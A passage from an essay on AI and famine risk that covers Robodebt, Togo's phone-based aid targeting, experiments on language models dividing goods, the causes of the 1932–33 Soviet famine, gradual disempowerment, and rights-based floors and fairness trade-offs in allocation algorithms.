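Suppose someone earns A$26,000 in the first half of a year, then loses her job and correctly claims benefits for the second half. Averaging her income over the year's 26 fortnights gives A$1,000 a fortnight, so she appears to have hidden A$13,000 of income while on benefits. The government would demand repayment of benefits unless she could disprove this with old payslips. The calculation was right only for people with steady earnings, and people on benefits often have irregular earnings.

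The Federal Court heard that the government had unlawfully claimed about A$1.76 billion from some 433,000 people. People could appeal, and several won at a tribunal from 2017. The government did not challenge those rulings in a higher court, and it kept using the same method, income averaging, for everyone else. It abandoned the method in November 2019, when it conceded a test case, and announced refunds in 2020. A royal commission concluded in 2023 that officials had received legal advice against the method before the scheme began. It also heard from the families of young men who had died by suicide after receiving debt notices.

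Averaging income over the year hid the months in which people had none, much as annual averages of food in Chinese villages don't show the months when communal kitchens ran out. The scheme's errors came from a policy that officials chose and defended, and the software let them apply it to far more people than caseworkers could have checked by hand.

### Phone records in Togo

During the pandemic, Togo needed to get cash to poor people quickly and had no complete register of who they were. Its Novissi programme sent money by phone, first to informal workers, mainly in the capital. When it expanded to the 100 poorest districts in late 2020, it used a machine learning model to estimate poverty from mobile phone records. Researchers trained the model on surveys of people's spending, then applied it to phone subscribers who registered for help.

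Emily Aiken and colleagues assessed the method in *Machine learning and phone data can improve targeting of humanitarian aid* (2022). Their main measure was the exclusion error, the share of the poorest people whom a method leaves out. In the rural expansion, this was 53% for the phone method and 59% to 78% for the alternatives available to the government at the time, such as selecting people by district or occupation. In their simulations, the phone method's exclusion errors were 9% to 35% higher than a full register of households would have produced, depending on the method of ranking.

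The phone method was a success, because a register would have taken too long to build in a pandemic. But it still missed 53% of the poorest people, and that figure leaves out people with no phone because it comes from a survey of phone users.

A later randomised trial in Togo found that the payments improved food security and mental health. The researchers could not detect these gains from phone records alone, although similar records had been fairly good at telling poorer people from richer ones. This is a serious limitation for famine relief because a labourer's access to food can collapse within weeks, and a model that ranks people well by their usual poverty could miss that collapse.

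### Language models as allocators

Researchers have also begun testing how language models divide scarce goods without being given a formula. In *Social Welfare Function Leaderboard* (2025), each of 20 models allocated tasks to members of a simulated community, who differed in how productively they could use them. The researchers scored the models on the community's total return and on how equally members shared it. Most models favoured total return and produced severe inequality. A model's general ability poorly predicted how well it allocated. Limiting the length of a model's answers or adding social pressure to its instructions could change its choices.

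Hosseini and Khanna, in *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models* (2025), gave models goods, and sometimes money, to divide. The models often chose different divisions from the ones people preferred, and failed to use the money to compensate whoever got the worse goods. Some models did much better when they could pick from a list of possible divisions instead of working one out. This suggests some unfair results came from poor calculation rather than a preference for inequality.

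*Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) asked models to choose between two patients for one kidney. Unlike the human participants, the models rarely declined to choose, even when they had the option of tossing a coin. Further training on a few examples often made their choices more like people's.

These experiments used models that are now several generations old, and no real person depended on the results. But they show that a language model can favour a total that nobody wrote into its instructions. An agency that used one to distribute food would therefore need to test the model's allocations, and retest them after changing the model or the wording of its instructions.

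### How closely the failures resemble famine

The closest parallels with the famines are particular failures within these systems, not their use of AI. Jordan's system misranked some families and Togo's phone method missed some people, but these were mostly ordinary targeting errors, which any method of choosing people for a limited programme would make to some extent.

| System | Closest parallel in the famines | Time before a general correction |
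|---|---|---|
| US health score | Need measured by money in Bengal | Not known |
| Jharkhand's reduced deliveries | Chinese quotas based on grain that did not exist | Three months |
| Telangana's cancellations | Loss of a legal claim to food | Incomplete after ten years |
| Robodebt | Annual averages that hid months of shortage | About four years |

These cases don't show how often allocation systems fail. Journalists, researchers and courts investigated most of these cases because something seemed wrong, and systems that work well attract less attention. It is easier to judge how many people the errors affected: hundreds of thousands in Australia and over a million in Jharkhand, although many in Jharkhand lost access only temporarily.

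Human officials are not clearly better. The doctors in the US study barely corrected the score, and Indian ration dealers were stealing grain long before anyone automated the checks. Researcher Abinash Dash Choudhary argued in The Wire that in the most common fraud, a dealer hands over less than the full ration, which a fingerprint check does not prevent. But people can ask a local official for an explanation. S. Q. Masood, the activist who brought the Telangana case, said officials used to be able to give one but now "just don't know".

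Families in Telangana who lost their cards also had another way to get food. Officials refused Maher Bee a card because of a car her family did not own, so she bought ration rice from dealers who had diverted it, paying 10 rupees a kilogram instead of three. Chinese peasants in 1959 had no legal market for food. If a family could get food only through an AI allocator, a wrongful cancellation could kill its members within weeks, and even Jharkhand's three-month correction would come too late.

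## What if those in control do not want everyone fed?

Bismillah Bee lost her rations because software mistook her husband for a car owner. More accurate records would have protected her, but they do not protect people whom a government is willing to let starve. The Soviet famine of 1932–33 is a good case for separating these two dangers because historians still disagree about whether it was a planning failure or an attack on Ukrainians.

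Estimates of the death toll range from 5 million to 10.8 million. About 40% of the victims died in Ukraine, then a Soviet republic, where the death rate was at least four times Russia's. From late 1929 the state forced peasants into collective farms, and it took their grain to feed the cities and pay for foreign machinery. The 1931 harvest was poor, but procurement stayed high, and hungry villagers ate their seed grain. The 1932 harvest was worse. Stalin sent two of his closest deputies to enforce the quotas in Ukraine and the North Caucasus, and officials seized other foods from villages that fell short. In January 1933 Moscow closed the borders of both regions to stop peasants from leaving, and deaths peaked over the next few months.

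### Ukraine's grain in 1932

*The Causes of Ukrainian Famine Mortality, 1932-33* (Markevich, Naumenko and Qian, 2024) assembles the fullest regional data on the famine, mostly from archives that opened after the Soviet Union fell. The government had exaggerated the official harvest figures, so the paper corrects them using a secret report that gave procurement as a share of each region's harvest. The state had weighed the grain it collected, so dividing that weight by the share gives the size of the crop. In 1932 the state took 4.2 million tons from Ukraine, about 46% of a crop of 9.1 million.

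| Ukraine after the 1932 harvest | Grain per person per day |
|---|---|
| What villagers had left after procurement | 0.50 kg |
| If everyone in Ukraine had shared the whole crop | 0.79 kg |
| If villagers had kept the whole crop | 1.01 kg |
| Estimated need | 0.78 kg |
| Level below which regions had famine in 1921–22 | 0.63 kg |

The other republics grew enough grain for about 1 kilogram per person a day, so on these figures nobody outside Ukraine needed Ukrainian grain to survive.

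An equal share of Ukraine's own crop would barely have met the estimated need, and the calculation leaves out storage losses and includes grain that farms should have kept for seed. But the estimate of need is generous, allowing 3,750 calories a day for a man doing heavy work. An equal share would have fallen to the famine level of 1921–22 only if the crop had been about a fifth smaller than estimated. Ukraine could probably have avoided mass starvation by keeping its grain, though with little to spare.

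### Who died

Soviet officials did not record famine deaths by ethnicity. Markevich and colleagues therefore compared 19 provinces of Russia, Ukraine and Belarus, counting Ukraine as one province, to see whether deaths rose more where more of the population was Ukrainian. In simplified form, they estimated

deaths per person = β × (Ukrainian share × famine) + γ × (grain per person × famine) + other factors,

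where "famine" is 1 for the famine year and 0 for all others. The other factors include the size of the urban population, lasting differences between provinces and changes that affected the whole country. If people died because their province grew too little, γ should be negative. If policy fell harder on Ukrainians, β should be positive.

The study estimated that, among provinces with similar harvests and cities, an entirely Ukrainian province would have had 51 more deaths per 1,000 people than one with no Ukrainians. The average death rate in normal years was 21 per 1,000. The study found no sign that provinces with more grain per person had fewer deaths.

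If β were zero, so that Ukrainians died at the same rate as everyone else, estimated excess deaths in Ukraine would fall from 1.51 million to 0.12 million, a reduction of 92%. Across all three republics, they would fall by 77%.

Several checks support the link with ethnicity. A quarter of the Ukrainians in the data lived outside Ukraine, and there too death rates were higher where Ukrainians made up more of the population, even when comparing districts within the same province. Other minorities did not have unusually high death rates. Ukrainian areas also did not suffer more than others in the Russian famine of 1892, so long-standing differences in farming or customs are an unlikely explanation.

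The exact figure of 92%, which is based on deaths, is less certain. The bias explained 54% of the missing births in Ukraine, and 50% of the missing survivors when the researchers counted how many people born in each year were still alive in 1939. These measures capture different losses, but they suggest treating 92% as the top of the range.

About half of the effect came through procurement. Other things equal, the state took 18 percentage points more of the harvest from a fully Ukrainian province than from one with no Ukrainians. The researchers estimate that bias in how much grain people could keep caused 57% of the excess deaths in Ukraine. The rest may have come from the seizure of other foods, unequal relief and restrictions on movement.

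The government's first five-year plan, published in 1928, was already biased against Ukrainians. It left Ukrainian areas 0.275 kilograms less grain per person a day than other areas with the same production target. The difference was about a third of what a person needed, but no one would have starved because of it if harvests had been as large as the planners expected. The government therefore meant to leave Ukrainians with less, though the targets do not show that it already meant to kill them.

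### The closed border

Markevich and colleagues also compared districts on both sides of the Ukrainian-Russian border. Between 1928 and 1933, death rates rose much more on the Ukrainian side, with an abrupt difference at the border of 25 to 36 deaths per 1,000 people. If hungry people had been free to cross, many would have gone where there was more food, and death rates on the two sides should have been closer. Survivors also remembered far fewer deaths on the Russian side.

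The gap disappears after adjusting for the share of Ukrainians in each district. A mainly Russian district just inside Ukraine therefore did no worse, on average, than a similar district just outside it. This fits a policy aimed at an ethnic group better than one aimed at a territory. The comparison therefore cannot show how many people the travel ban killed, because heavier procurement from Ukrainian villages could produce the same gap. Some starving people would also have been too weak to leave even with the border open.

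### The case against a deliberate famine

Nobody has found an order to starve Ukraine. Davies and Wheatcroft (2006), in *Stalin and the Soviet Famine of 1932-33*, say they found no direct or indirect evidence that Stalin set out to starve the peasants. His closest associates, writing to him in secret, treated the deaths as an evil that officials should reduce. Moscow lowered the quota for Ukraine's peasants three times, from 5.83 million tons to 3.77 million. Between February and July 1933 the Politburo, the Communist Party's ruling committee, issued 35 secret decisions to send food to the countryside, mainly to Ukraine and the North Caucasus. Grain exports fell from 4.8 million tons to 1.8 million in a year. Towns also went hungry, and by the summer of 1933 their death rates had at least doubled.

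Davies and Wheatcroft blame the famine on impossible industrial targets, bad weather and the leaders' belief that collective farming would soon produce record harvests. They also accuse Stalin of a "crime of omission" because he would not admit failure or seek grain from abroad. Robert Conquest, the historian who had done most to popularise the idea that the famine was deliberate, wrote to them in 2003 that Stalin had not purposely inflicted it, but could have prevented it and had put other Soviet interests before feeding the starving.

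Tauger (2001), in *Natural Disaster and Human Actions in the Soviet Famine of 1931-1933*, argues that the shortage was real and that the leaders did not understand it. He uses the annual reports of collective farms to estimate the 1932 harvest at 50 to 55 million tons, against an official figure of nearly 70 million. Plant disease, weeds and mice had destroyed much of a crop that looked healthy. Official commissions had raised the farms' estimates by more than 20% in total because they suspected local people of hiding grain. In February 1933 Ukraine's party leader, Stanislav Kosior, noticed that the statistics showed a reasonable harvest while procurement had collapsed. He trusted the statistics and concluded that a poor harvest was not to blame.

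In *The Environmental Economy of the Soviet Famine in Ukraine in 1933*, Tauger (2023) accuses Naumenko of leaving out or misrepresenting evidence about these crop failures in her earlier work. *Stalin's Famine*, a summary of her research, reports that the 1932 harvest was nearly twice as large as the 1921 harvest and similar to the 1936 harvest, which was not followed by mass starvation. That comparison depends on the disputed harvest figures. Peasants had also lost about 40% of their cattle between 1929 and 1932, and they usually survived bad years by slaughtering animals.

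A small harvest can explain why the whole country was hungry, but not why Ukrainian districts lost more people than Russian districts with similar land and weather. The quota cuts also did not keep up with the falling harvest. By Markevich and colleagues' figures, the state took 43% of Ukraine's grain in 1931 and 46% in 1932. Food aid to Ukraine came to about 15 grams per person a day. The 1.8 million tons of grain that the Soviet Union still exported could have met the estimated needs of about 6 million people for a year.

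The missing order is weak evidence either way. On the World Socialist Web Site (2023), Wheatcroft recalled that he and Davies could not directly use the Politburo or secret police archives, though colleagues gave them access to some of the material. A dictator can also let people die without putting the decision in writing. The secret relief decisions are better evidence against a plan to kill as many Ukrainians as possible. Ellman (2007), in *Stalin and the Soviet famine of 1932*, suggests that starvation was a cheap substitute for mass deportations that the government had cancelled. Davies and Wheatcroft, answering an earlier version of this argument, say the government cancelled the deportations because the receiving regions could not absorb so many people.

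The evidence best fits a government that knew people were starving, kept taking their grain and took more of it from Ukrainians. The abstract of Naumenko's talk, *The political economic causes of the Soviet Great Famine, 1932–33*, describes the aim as controlling grain production rather than exterminating Ukrainians. Markevich and colleagues leave open when the leaders decided to let people die, and suggest that error and hostility may have combined. A government that suspects peasants of hiding grain will not lower their quota until it has proof that the crop failed, and it will wait longest to lower the quota of the group it distrusts most.

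### Famine as a political act

In *Mass Starvation* (2018), Alex de Waal argues that "starve" should be a verb with a subject and an object, because people in power starve other people. Crop failures and high prices matter, but modern governments can usually prevent mass death if they want to. His main question about a famine is therefore who caused it or let it continue, and what they gained.

He draws on the lawyer David Marcus, who distinguished four degrees of responsibility in *Famine Crimes in International Law* (2003):

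- incompetence, where a government cannot respond to a famine;
- indifference, where it could respond but does little;
- recklessness, where it continues a policy after learning that people are starving because of it;
- intent, where it uses hunger to destroy or subdue a group.

Marcus wanted international law to make it a crime to cause famine, whether recklessly or intentionally. The Soviet government was at least reckless, since it kept collecting grain after reports of starvation reached Moscow. Historians disagree mainly about whether it also intended people to starve.

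De Waal asks who is to blame for a famine, a question Sen's framework leaves out. His view fits wars and dictatorships best. It helps less when many people contribute to a famine that none of them intends, as when frightened traders in Bangladesh stored rice that others needed. A purely political explanation can also lead investigators to overlook errors that better information would fix, such as the inflated harvest figures that Tauger describes.

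### Who sets the objective

An AI allocator can do exactly what its users specify and still starve people, because the users may have specified an unequal result. Suppose again that three districts need 70 tons of grain each and the state has 300 tons, but now all of it arrives safely. The allocator must

maximise v × ln a + w × ln b + z × ln c, subject to a + b + c ≤ 300,

where a, b and c are the tons sent to districts A, B and C, and v, w and z are weights that an official chooses. The best plan divides the grain in proportion to the weights. If all three are 1, each district gets 100 tons. If the official lowers C's weight to 0.5, A and B get 120 tons each and C gets 60, which is 10 too few, even though the state has 90 tons more than the districts need in total.

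This program has no bug, its data are perfect, and its objective gives everyone some weight. Better harvest figures would only help the official take grain from C more precisely. Changing the formula would not help if the same official could change it back.

An auditor who could read the weights would immediately notice C's. A ruler who wanted to hide the bias could instead lower the weight of any district that had missed past delivery targets. In the Soviet Union in 1932, Ukrainians already had higher targets, so such a rule could have hit them hardest without naming them. Engineers could also introduce the bias unintentionally by training an allocator on the records of officials who had disbelieved one group more than others.

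### Officials who can refuse

Stalin needed thousands of people to collect the grain, and some of them objected. On 11 August 1932 he complained that party committees in about fifty Ukrainian districts had spoken out against the quotas, and warned that the government could lose Ukraine. Six days later Moscow made the first of its three quota cuts. The timing doesn't prove that the protests caused the cut, but it shows that he took local opposition seriously. This did not prevent the famine, and the state later arrested local officials in places that missed their quotas.

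*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that even a dictatorship depends on people who can question or refuse an order. Police officers and soldiers come from the population they control, and officials use their own judgement when they apply a rule. AI systems firmly under a ruler's control would not challenge him out of conviction. If an AI allocator managed every ration card, one person could cut off a district by changing one of the allocator's weights, and nobody would have to enter a farmhouse and take a family's last sack of grain.

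Human discretion can harm people as well as protect them. Soviet officials seized more food than Moscow had authorised, according to secret police reports that Davies and Wheatcroft cite, and an automated system might have followed the quotas more strictly. Developers could also train an AI allocator to refuse any order that would starve people. If every copy refused, a ruler would find them harder to get round than one stubborn official. But this protects people only if the ruler cannot retrain or replace the system.

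### Do rulers feed people because they need them?

Kulveit and colleagues argue more broadly that states have depended on people to work, pay taxes, fight and obey, which has given rulers a reason to keep them healthy, educated and reasonably content. If AI systems do most of the work, they will also generate most of the tax revenue, and automated police could make protest ineffective. Elections might continue, but governments would lose less by ignoring the results. In the extreme case, people could struggle to meet basic needs in a rich economy because AI businesses outbid them for land and energy.

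These authors draw a comparison with the rentier state, whose government lives on income such as oil revenue rather than on taxes from its citizens. Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine call the AI version the "intelligence curse", according to *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025). *Position* (2026) argues that governments should tax the use of AI before they lose their incentive to help citizens. As evidence, it says that most people in Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. This is wrong for Saudi Arabia and Oman, whose governments spend much of their oil income on jobs and subsidies for their citizens. Those citizens do, however, have little say in how their country is run. Oil states are therefore good evidence that people can lose political power when the state stops needing their taxes, but much weaker evidence that they will go hungry.

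The Soviet famine also complicates the argument, because Stalin needed peasants' labour and let them starve anyway. Between 7.5% and 11.3% of the Ukrainian peasantry died. Grain production in Ukrainian areas had recovered by 1936, but the rural population was still below its earlier level in 1939. Markevich and colleagues found that from 1933 the state sent these areas many more tractors, apparently to replace the lost workers. A government that needs a harvest may need only some of the people who grow it, and machines reduce that number. The need for labour still gave peasants some protection, since Moscow sent Ukraine grain for food as well as seed in March 1933, when farms had to sow the next crop.

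Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kulveit and colleagues describe a society sliding towards disaster with almost no opposition. Their scenario includes feedback that worsens the decline but none that slows it, though people who saw it coming would organise, vote and fight over it. This is a fair criticism of the scenario as a forecast, but resistance does not always protect people. Secret police reports suggest that Ukrainian peasants resisted collective farming more than other peasants did, which may be why the government treated them more harshly.

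Governments also feed many people whose work they do not need, such as pensioners and disabled people, partly because these people vote, have legal rights and have relatives who work. Automation would leave some of those reasons in place. It could also make food so cheap that a ruler would gain almost nothing by withholding it, whereas the Soviet government used grain to pay for factories. A ruler who wanted to punish a group would still have a reason to withhold food.

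### When output rises and labour buys less

A household can also lose its food without any hostile ruler. In Sen's terms, most people in a market economy eat because their own labour gives them an exchange entitlement to food. The average wage is

w = λ × (Y ÷ L),

where Y is total output, L is the amount of labour and λ is labour's share of income. Suppose automation raises output per worker from 100 to 150 while labour's share falls from 60% to 30%. The wage then falls from 60 to 45, although the economy has grown by half. The labourer in the earlier example, whose wages bought 50 kilograms of rice a month, could now buy 37.5. If AI companies also bid up the cost of land and energy until rice cost half as much again, he could buy only 25 kilograms, 5 fewer than his household needs. A labourer who lost his job would have no wage at all.

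The wage does not have to fall. If labour's share dropped only to 50% in this example, the wage would rise to 75, and the worker would break even at 40%. In *Resolving the automation paradox*, Autor and Kausik (2026) argue that a fall in labour's share would raise wages in rich countries. Using data from the United States and 11 other countries, they estimate that labour's share is above the level at which wages would be highest. For the United States, they estimate that cutting the share by 1% of its current size would raise the average wage by about 2.4%. They attribute 16% of the growth in American wages between 1954 and 2019 to the falling share.

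The US labour share fell from 67.8% in 1987 to 58.4% in 2019, according to official statistics that Autor and Kausik cite, though Kulveit and colleagues describe it as stable at around 60% for over a century. Economists' explanations for the fall include new technology, globalisation, weaker unions and the growing power of large companies.

Autor and Kausik's result is a good reason not to treat a falling labour share as proof that workers are getting poorer. It is less reassuring about hunger, because it concerns the average wage, which can rise while some workers lose their jobs, much as average food supplies in China hid starving villages. It also assumes competitive markets, and they accept that wages would fall if companies gained their larger share through market power. Their American data end in 2019, before modern AI could replace much office work. They also warn that if workers own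 little capital, a falling labour share could bring the political dangers of oil states.

Governments could replace lost wages with payments, but they may struggle to fund them. *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure* (2026) estimates that automation in the European Union could raise output and tax revenue without easing the strain on public budgets. Much depends on whether governments expand public services, which need many workers, as the economy grows.

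Autor and Kausik cite Norway, a democracy that puts its oil profits into a public fund, as evidence that a country can share income from capital widely. For a worker whose labour no longer buys enough food, a payment from such a fund could restore the entitlement. But the entitlement would then come from a transfer that the government could reduce or stop. Kulveit and colleagues warn that a state that once depended on its citizens' taxes would instead have economic power over them.

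## Which rights constraints would protect people, and what do they cost?

A government that feeds people from a public fund can cut the payments, so it matters whether people have a right to them. Philosophers disagree about whether such a right would limit what a planner may do to people, guarantee them a minimum, or count as one of the results the planner should aim for. Engineers would build each kind of right into an AI allocator differently.

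### Limits, guarantees and goals

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the American philosopher Robert Nozick treated rights as side constraints, which are limits on what anyone may do to a person, however much good would result. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy*, he thought people may accept a loss now for their own later benefit, but that society is not a larger person who gains when one member suffers for another. Suppose a murderer is about to kill three people, and a bystander can stop him only by killing an innocent fourth person. A planner who wanted as few murders as possible would tell the bystander to kill that person, but Nozick's constraint forbids it.

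A constraint against taking the food that farmers need would have stopped much of China's procurement. But Nozick's rights are negative, so they forbid harm but do not require help. In the three-district example, the plan that delivers the most grain sends none to district C, which violates no such right unless the grain belonged to C. Most of the labourers who starved in Bengal also had no property taken from them. Nozick left open whether rights may be violated to avoid "catastrophic moral horror", an exception that could cover famine.

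Henry Shue, another American philosopher, argued in *Basic Rights* (1980) for a right to subsistence, which includes adequate food, clean water, clothing and shelter. In his view, people enjoy a right only if society protects it against standard threats, meaning common and serious dangers that it can do something about. A man who has not yet been attacked, but whom anyone could attack with impunity, does not enjoy his right to safety. Tomalty, in *The Link between Subsistence and Human Rights*, sets out Shue's argument in steps:

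1. If everyone has a right to one thing, and must have a second thing to enjoy it, then everyone has a right to the second thing too.
2. People have some rights, such as the right not to suffer torture.
3. Nobody can enjoy any right without secure subsistence.
4. Everyone therefore has a right to subsistence.

The third step is the most doubtful. A starving woman may be too weak to attend a political meeting, but a court can still treat her as an equal. Shue's better reason is that hungry people are easy to coerce. If an AI allocator is a family's only source of food, whoever controls the allocator can make the family give up its other rights.

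The philosopher Onora O'Neill objects to a universal moral right to food because a right must be a claim against somebody in particular. Everyone can refrain from torturing everyone else, but nobody can feed all the hungry, so a hungry person cannot say which stranger has wronged her. Tomalty accepts this objection but thinks a modified version of Shue's argument might support a legal right. Legislators can meet O'Neill's objection by naming the office that must supply the food.

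Sen took a third position in *Rights and Agency* (1982), proposing that the fulfilment of rights be counted among the goals by which people judge an action. In one of his examples, a woman can save a friend from a violent gang only by breaking into another man's room to find out where the friend is. A strict side constraint forbids the break-in, while Sen's approach lets her weigh a small violation against a large one. In *Property and Hunger* (1988), Sen applied similar reasoning to food. He called the right not to be hungry a moral claim about which institutions people should build, and argued that property rights lose much of their moral force if they lead to starvation.

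Sen's approach would let a government seize a merchant's grain to feed labourers, which is a strong point in its favour. But it treats rights as goals that can be outweighed, so a planner who counts fulfilled rights could still abandon one district to fulfil more rights elsewhere. Guaranteeing people food therefore requires a constraint. Sen's weighing is most useful when a planner cannot satisfy every constraint at once.

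### The cost of a floor in tons

In the three-district example, each district needs 70 tons, and half the grain sent to C never arrives. Floor constraints would require the allocator to

maximise 0.95a + 0.95b + 0.5c, subject to a + b + c ≤ 300, 0.95a ≥ 70, 0.95b ≥ 70 and 0.5c ≥ 70.

Every ton sent to C still lowers the total, so the allocator sends C the minimum of 140 tons. The other 160 go to A and B, where 152 arrive, for example 76 in each. Every district now has enough, but the total is 222 tons, which is 63 tons (22%) less than the 285 without floors.

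To raise C's floor from 70 to 71 tons, the allocator would have to send C two more tons. C would receive one more ton and A and B would receive 1.9 tons less, so the total received would fall by 0.9 tons, which is the shadow price of C's floor. The shadow price is the same for each of the 70 tons, so the floor reduces the total by 70 × 0.9 = 63 tons. The floors for A and B have a shadow price of zero because both districts already get more than 70 tons.

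If a share r of the grain sent to C arrives, the shadow price is 0.95 ÷ r − 1. Repairing the road so that 80% arrives would cut the shadow price from 0.9 to 0.19 and raise the total to 272 tons. So a high shadow price is a good reason to repair the road, though a planner could also treat it as a reason to give up on C.

The 22% loss also overstates the harm, because without floors A and B receive 145 tons more than they need. The floors reduce this surplus to 12 tons and feed a district that would otherwise starve.

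### A floor as extra weight

Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, prove a general version of this result. They consider an AI system whose decisions affect many people, such as one that chooses which charity receives donated food. Each option has measurable features, and each person n values it by a weighted sum of those features, with weights θₙ. One list of numbers, ψ, then summarises the effect of all the system's decisions. Person n's welfare is θₙ · ψ, the sum of the numbers in ψ after each is multiplied by that person's weight for it.

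Choosing the best ψ is a linear programme, like Kantorovich's farm problem. A floor bₙ on person n's welfare adds one more linear constraint, θₙ · ψ ≥ bₙ. If some ψ satisfies every floor, the best one also maximises

Σ (wₙ + ηₙ) θₙ · ψ,

where wₙ is the person's ordinary weight and ηₙ is extra weight, which is never negative. It is zero for anyone who is above their floor. For the others, it equals the shadow price of the floor. Wojtowicz and colleagues also prove that the total falls at least as fast with each further rise in a floor as with the one before.

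In the district example, C's extra weight is 0.9, so each ton that arrives there counts as 1.9 tons. A ton sent to C is therefore worth 0.5 × 1.9 = 0.95, the same as a ton sent to A or B, and every way of dividing the grain gets the same score. With a total weight of 1.8, the allocator would send C nothing, and with a total weight of 2, it would send C everything and A and B would starve. Wojtowicz and colleagues say that a designer can implement a floor as extra weight, but in a linear problem like this one, the weight alone does not determine the plan. The designer would also have to solve the problem with the floor to learn the right weight, and solve it again whenever the road changed, so it is safer to write the floor itself into the program.

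The researchers tested floors on the preferences of 2,387 people who had compared answers from language models. When the system maximised total welfare or was trained in the standard way on pooled human feedback, some people did worse than if it had chosen at random. Floors removed these losses but lowered average welfare, mostly because a few people's floors were hard to meet. Welfare in this test means getting the answers one prefers, so the test cannot show how much a food floor would lower average welfare. A floor also cannot guarantee anything that the features leave out, so a person can be above it and still go without something they need.

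### Other ways to protect the worst-off

Leximin is a more demanding version of maximin. It makes the smallest delivery as large as possible, then the second smallest, and so on. An advantage is that designers can use it without knowing how much grain each district needs. But leximin keeps diverting grain to the worst-off district even after that district has enough. If only 5% of C's grain arrived, both leximin and maximin would leave all three districts starving.

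A designer can also limit the probability of a shortfall. This matters because a plan that meets a floor on average will often miss it. Suppose the share of C's grain that arrives follows a bell curve around 50%, with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. If the allocator sends 140 tons, C has only an even chance of getting 70. For a 95% chance, the allocator must send c tons, where

c × (0.5 − 1.645 × 0.02) = 70,

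which gives about 150 tons.

| Rule | Tons sent to A, B and C | Tons expected to arrive | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest total | 150, 150, 0 | 142.5, 142.5, 0 | 285 |
| Floor of 70 tons | 80, 80, 140 | 76, 76, 70 | 222 |
| Leximin | 77, 77, 146 | 73, 73, 73 | 219 |
| 95% chance that C gets 70 tons | 75, 75, 150 | 71, 71, 75 | 218 |

The extra safety takes only about 4 tons here. But if the standard deviation were 5 points, C would need 168 tons, and A and B could spare at most 153 without going short themselves. With 153 tons, C would have about an 80% chance of having enough. Even a district with only a 5% chance of a shortfall each year has a 40% chance of at least one in ten years. Limiting the probability of a shortfall also doesn't limit how severe it may be.

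A cap on the largest share does not protect the worst-off. If no district could have more than half the grain, the plan with the highest total would still send 150 tons each to A and B and nothing to C. *Computable Fairness* (Park and Kim, 2026) combines a cap with a formula that gives everyone a positive share. Park and Kim designed this method to divide computing power among AI agents, and it gives larger shares to agents with higher scores. If the scores were the districts' delivery rates, C could get at most a third of the grain, or 100 tons, but it needs 140.

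A floor is still necessary even with a carefully built welfare index. Kandasamy (2026), in *The Human Utility Factor*, multiplies scores for people's agency, their well-being and economic stability, so that a low score on any of them should pull down the result. In a simulated economy, learning agents still scored well with a lot of automation and little redistribution. Kandasamy concludes that governments must separately enforce a minimum level of redistribution. One simulation is weak evidence about real economies, but it shows how an optimiser can score well on an index while defeating its purpose.

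### The price of fairness

Economists and operations researchers call the share of the highest possible total that a fair rule gives up the price of fairness. For leximin in the district example, it is 23%. Dimitris Bertsimas, Vivek Farias and Nikolaos Trichakis, who introduced the measure in 2011, worked out how high it can go. If n people could each get the same amount when the planner favoured them alone, max-min fairness costs at most

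1 − 4n ÷ (n + 1)²

of the total. That is 11% for two people, 67% for ten and 96% for a hundred.

Maximising the sum of logarithms, which researchers call proportional fairness, loses less of the total. Cao, Ding and Granot (2023) prove in *Tight Bounds for The Price of Fairness* that with two such people the loss is at most 6.7%. But for large groups with unequal possibilities, the loss can approach the whole total under either rule. It is greatest when one person could gain a great deal and everyone else very little.

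These are upper limits, and typical losses can be much smaller. *Asymptotic Max-Min Fair Allocation with Random Utilities* (Glazner and Leshem, 2026) studies items that can't be split, such as houses, and assumes that how much each person values each item is random and independent. As the numbers of people and items grow together, the share of total value lost to max-min fairness tends to zero, provided extremely high valuations are rare enough. This happens because people want different things, so a planner can give nearly everyone something they like. For example, if 1,000 people value 1,000 items at random between 0 and 1, the worst-off person can get an item worth about 1 − (ln 1000)/1000, or 0.993.

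This is reassuring for housing or school places but not for famine relief, where everyone wants the same grain and some places are always harder to reach. The extra grain needed to protect people in those places depends mainly on how many of them there are. Suppose that 5% of a country's food need is in districts where delivering a ton takes twice as much grain as elsewhere. Each ton delivered there takes one extra ton, so a floor for those districts takes extra grain equal to 5% of the country's need. The floors in the district example took so much grain because a third of the need was in C. In many countries, protecting the people a maximiser is most likely to leave out would take fairly little extra grain because there are few of them.

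### When there is not enough for every floor

The theorem about extra weight applies only if some plan satisfies every floor. If the allocator had 200 tons instead of 300, no plan would, because delivering 70 tons to each district takes 287. Nozick's rights avoid this problem because everyone can refrain from harming others at the same time. Rights to food cannot all be met when there is too little food, so a designer has to add a triage rule for choosing who receives less than the floor.

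| Triage rule with 200 tons | Delivered to A | Delivered to B | Delivered to C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest total shortfall | 70 | 70 | 26 |
| Equal deliveries | 49 | 49 | 49 |
| At least 40 each, then the highest total | 57 | 57 | 40 |

If a district can survive on 40 tons, only the rule that minimises the total shortfall causes mass death of these rules, because it puts the whole shortage on C, the most expensive district to supply. A second, lower floor of 40 tons prevents this. But 150 tons would not be enough to give every district even 40, so officials would have to choose between saving the most people and holding a lottery that gives everyone an equal chance. Philosophers have not settled which is right, but officials should at least choose publicly before the shortage, when nobody knows whose district will be worst off.

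Programmers often avoid unsolvable problems by letting the program break a constraint in return for a penalty. This can remove a floor without warning. In the original example, with 300 tons, a penalty of 0.5 for each ton of shortfall would be lower than C's shadow price of 0.9, so the allocator would send C nothing even though there was enough for everyone. If there is a real shortage and the program instead stops and reports that it is 87 tons short, officials know how much to import.

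### People without a floor

A floor protects only the people recorded in the data. Wojtowicz and colleagues found that when they removed someone whose floor took a lot of resources to meet, everyone else gained. In the district example, deleting C would raise the recorded total from 222 tons to 285. An organisation that judges its allocator by the total therefore has a reason to lose track of the people who are hardest to feed. Wrongly cancelling a family's ration removes its floor in the same way. An independent population count would help, as would a rule that people keep their food until an official proves them ineligible.

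Whoever sets a floor can also lower it, and Wojtowicz and colleagues note that choosing floors gives that person power. Each ton cut from C's floor would raise the total by 0.9 tons. The temptation to lower a floor is greatest where food is hardest to deliver, so the authority that sets floors should not gain from a higher total.

### India's legal floor

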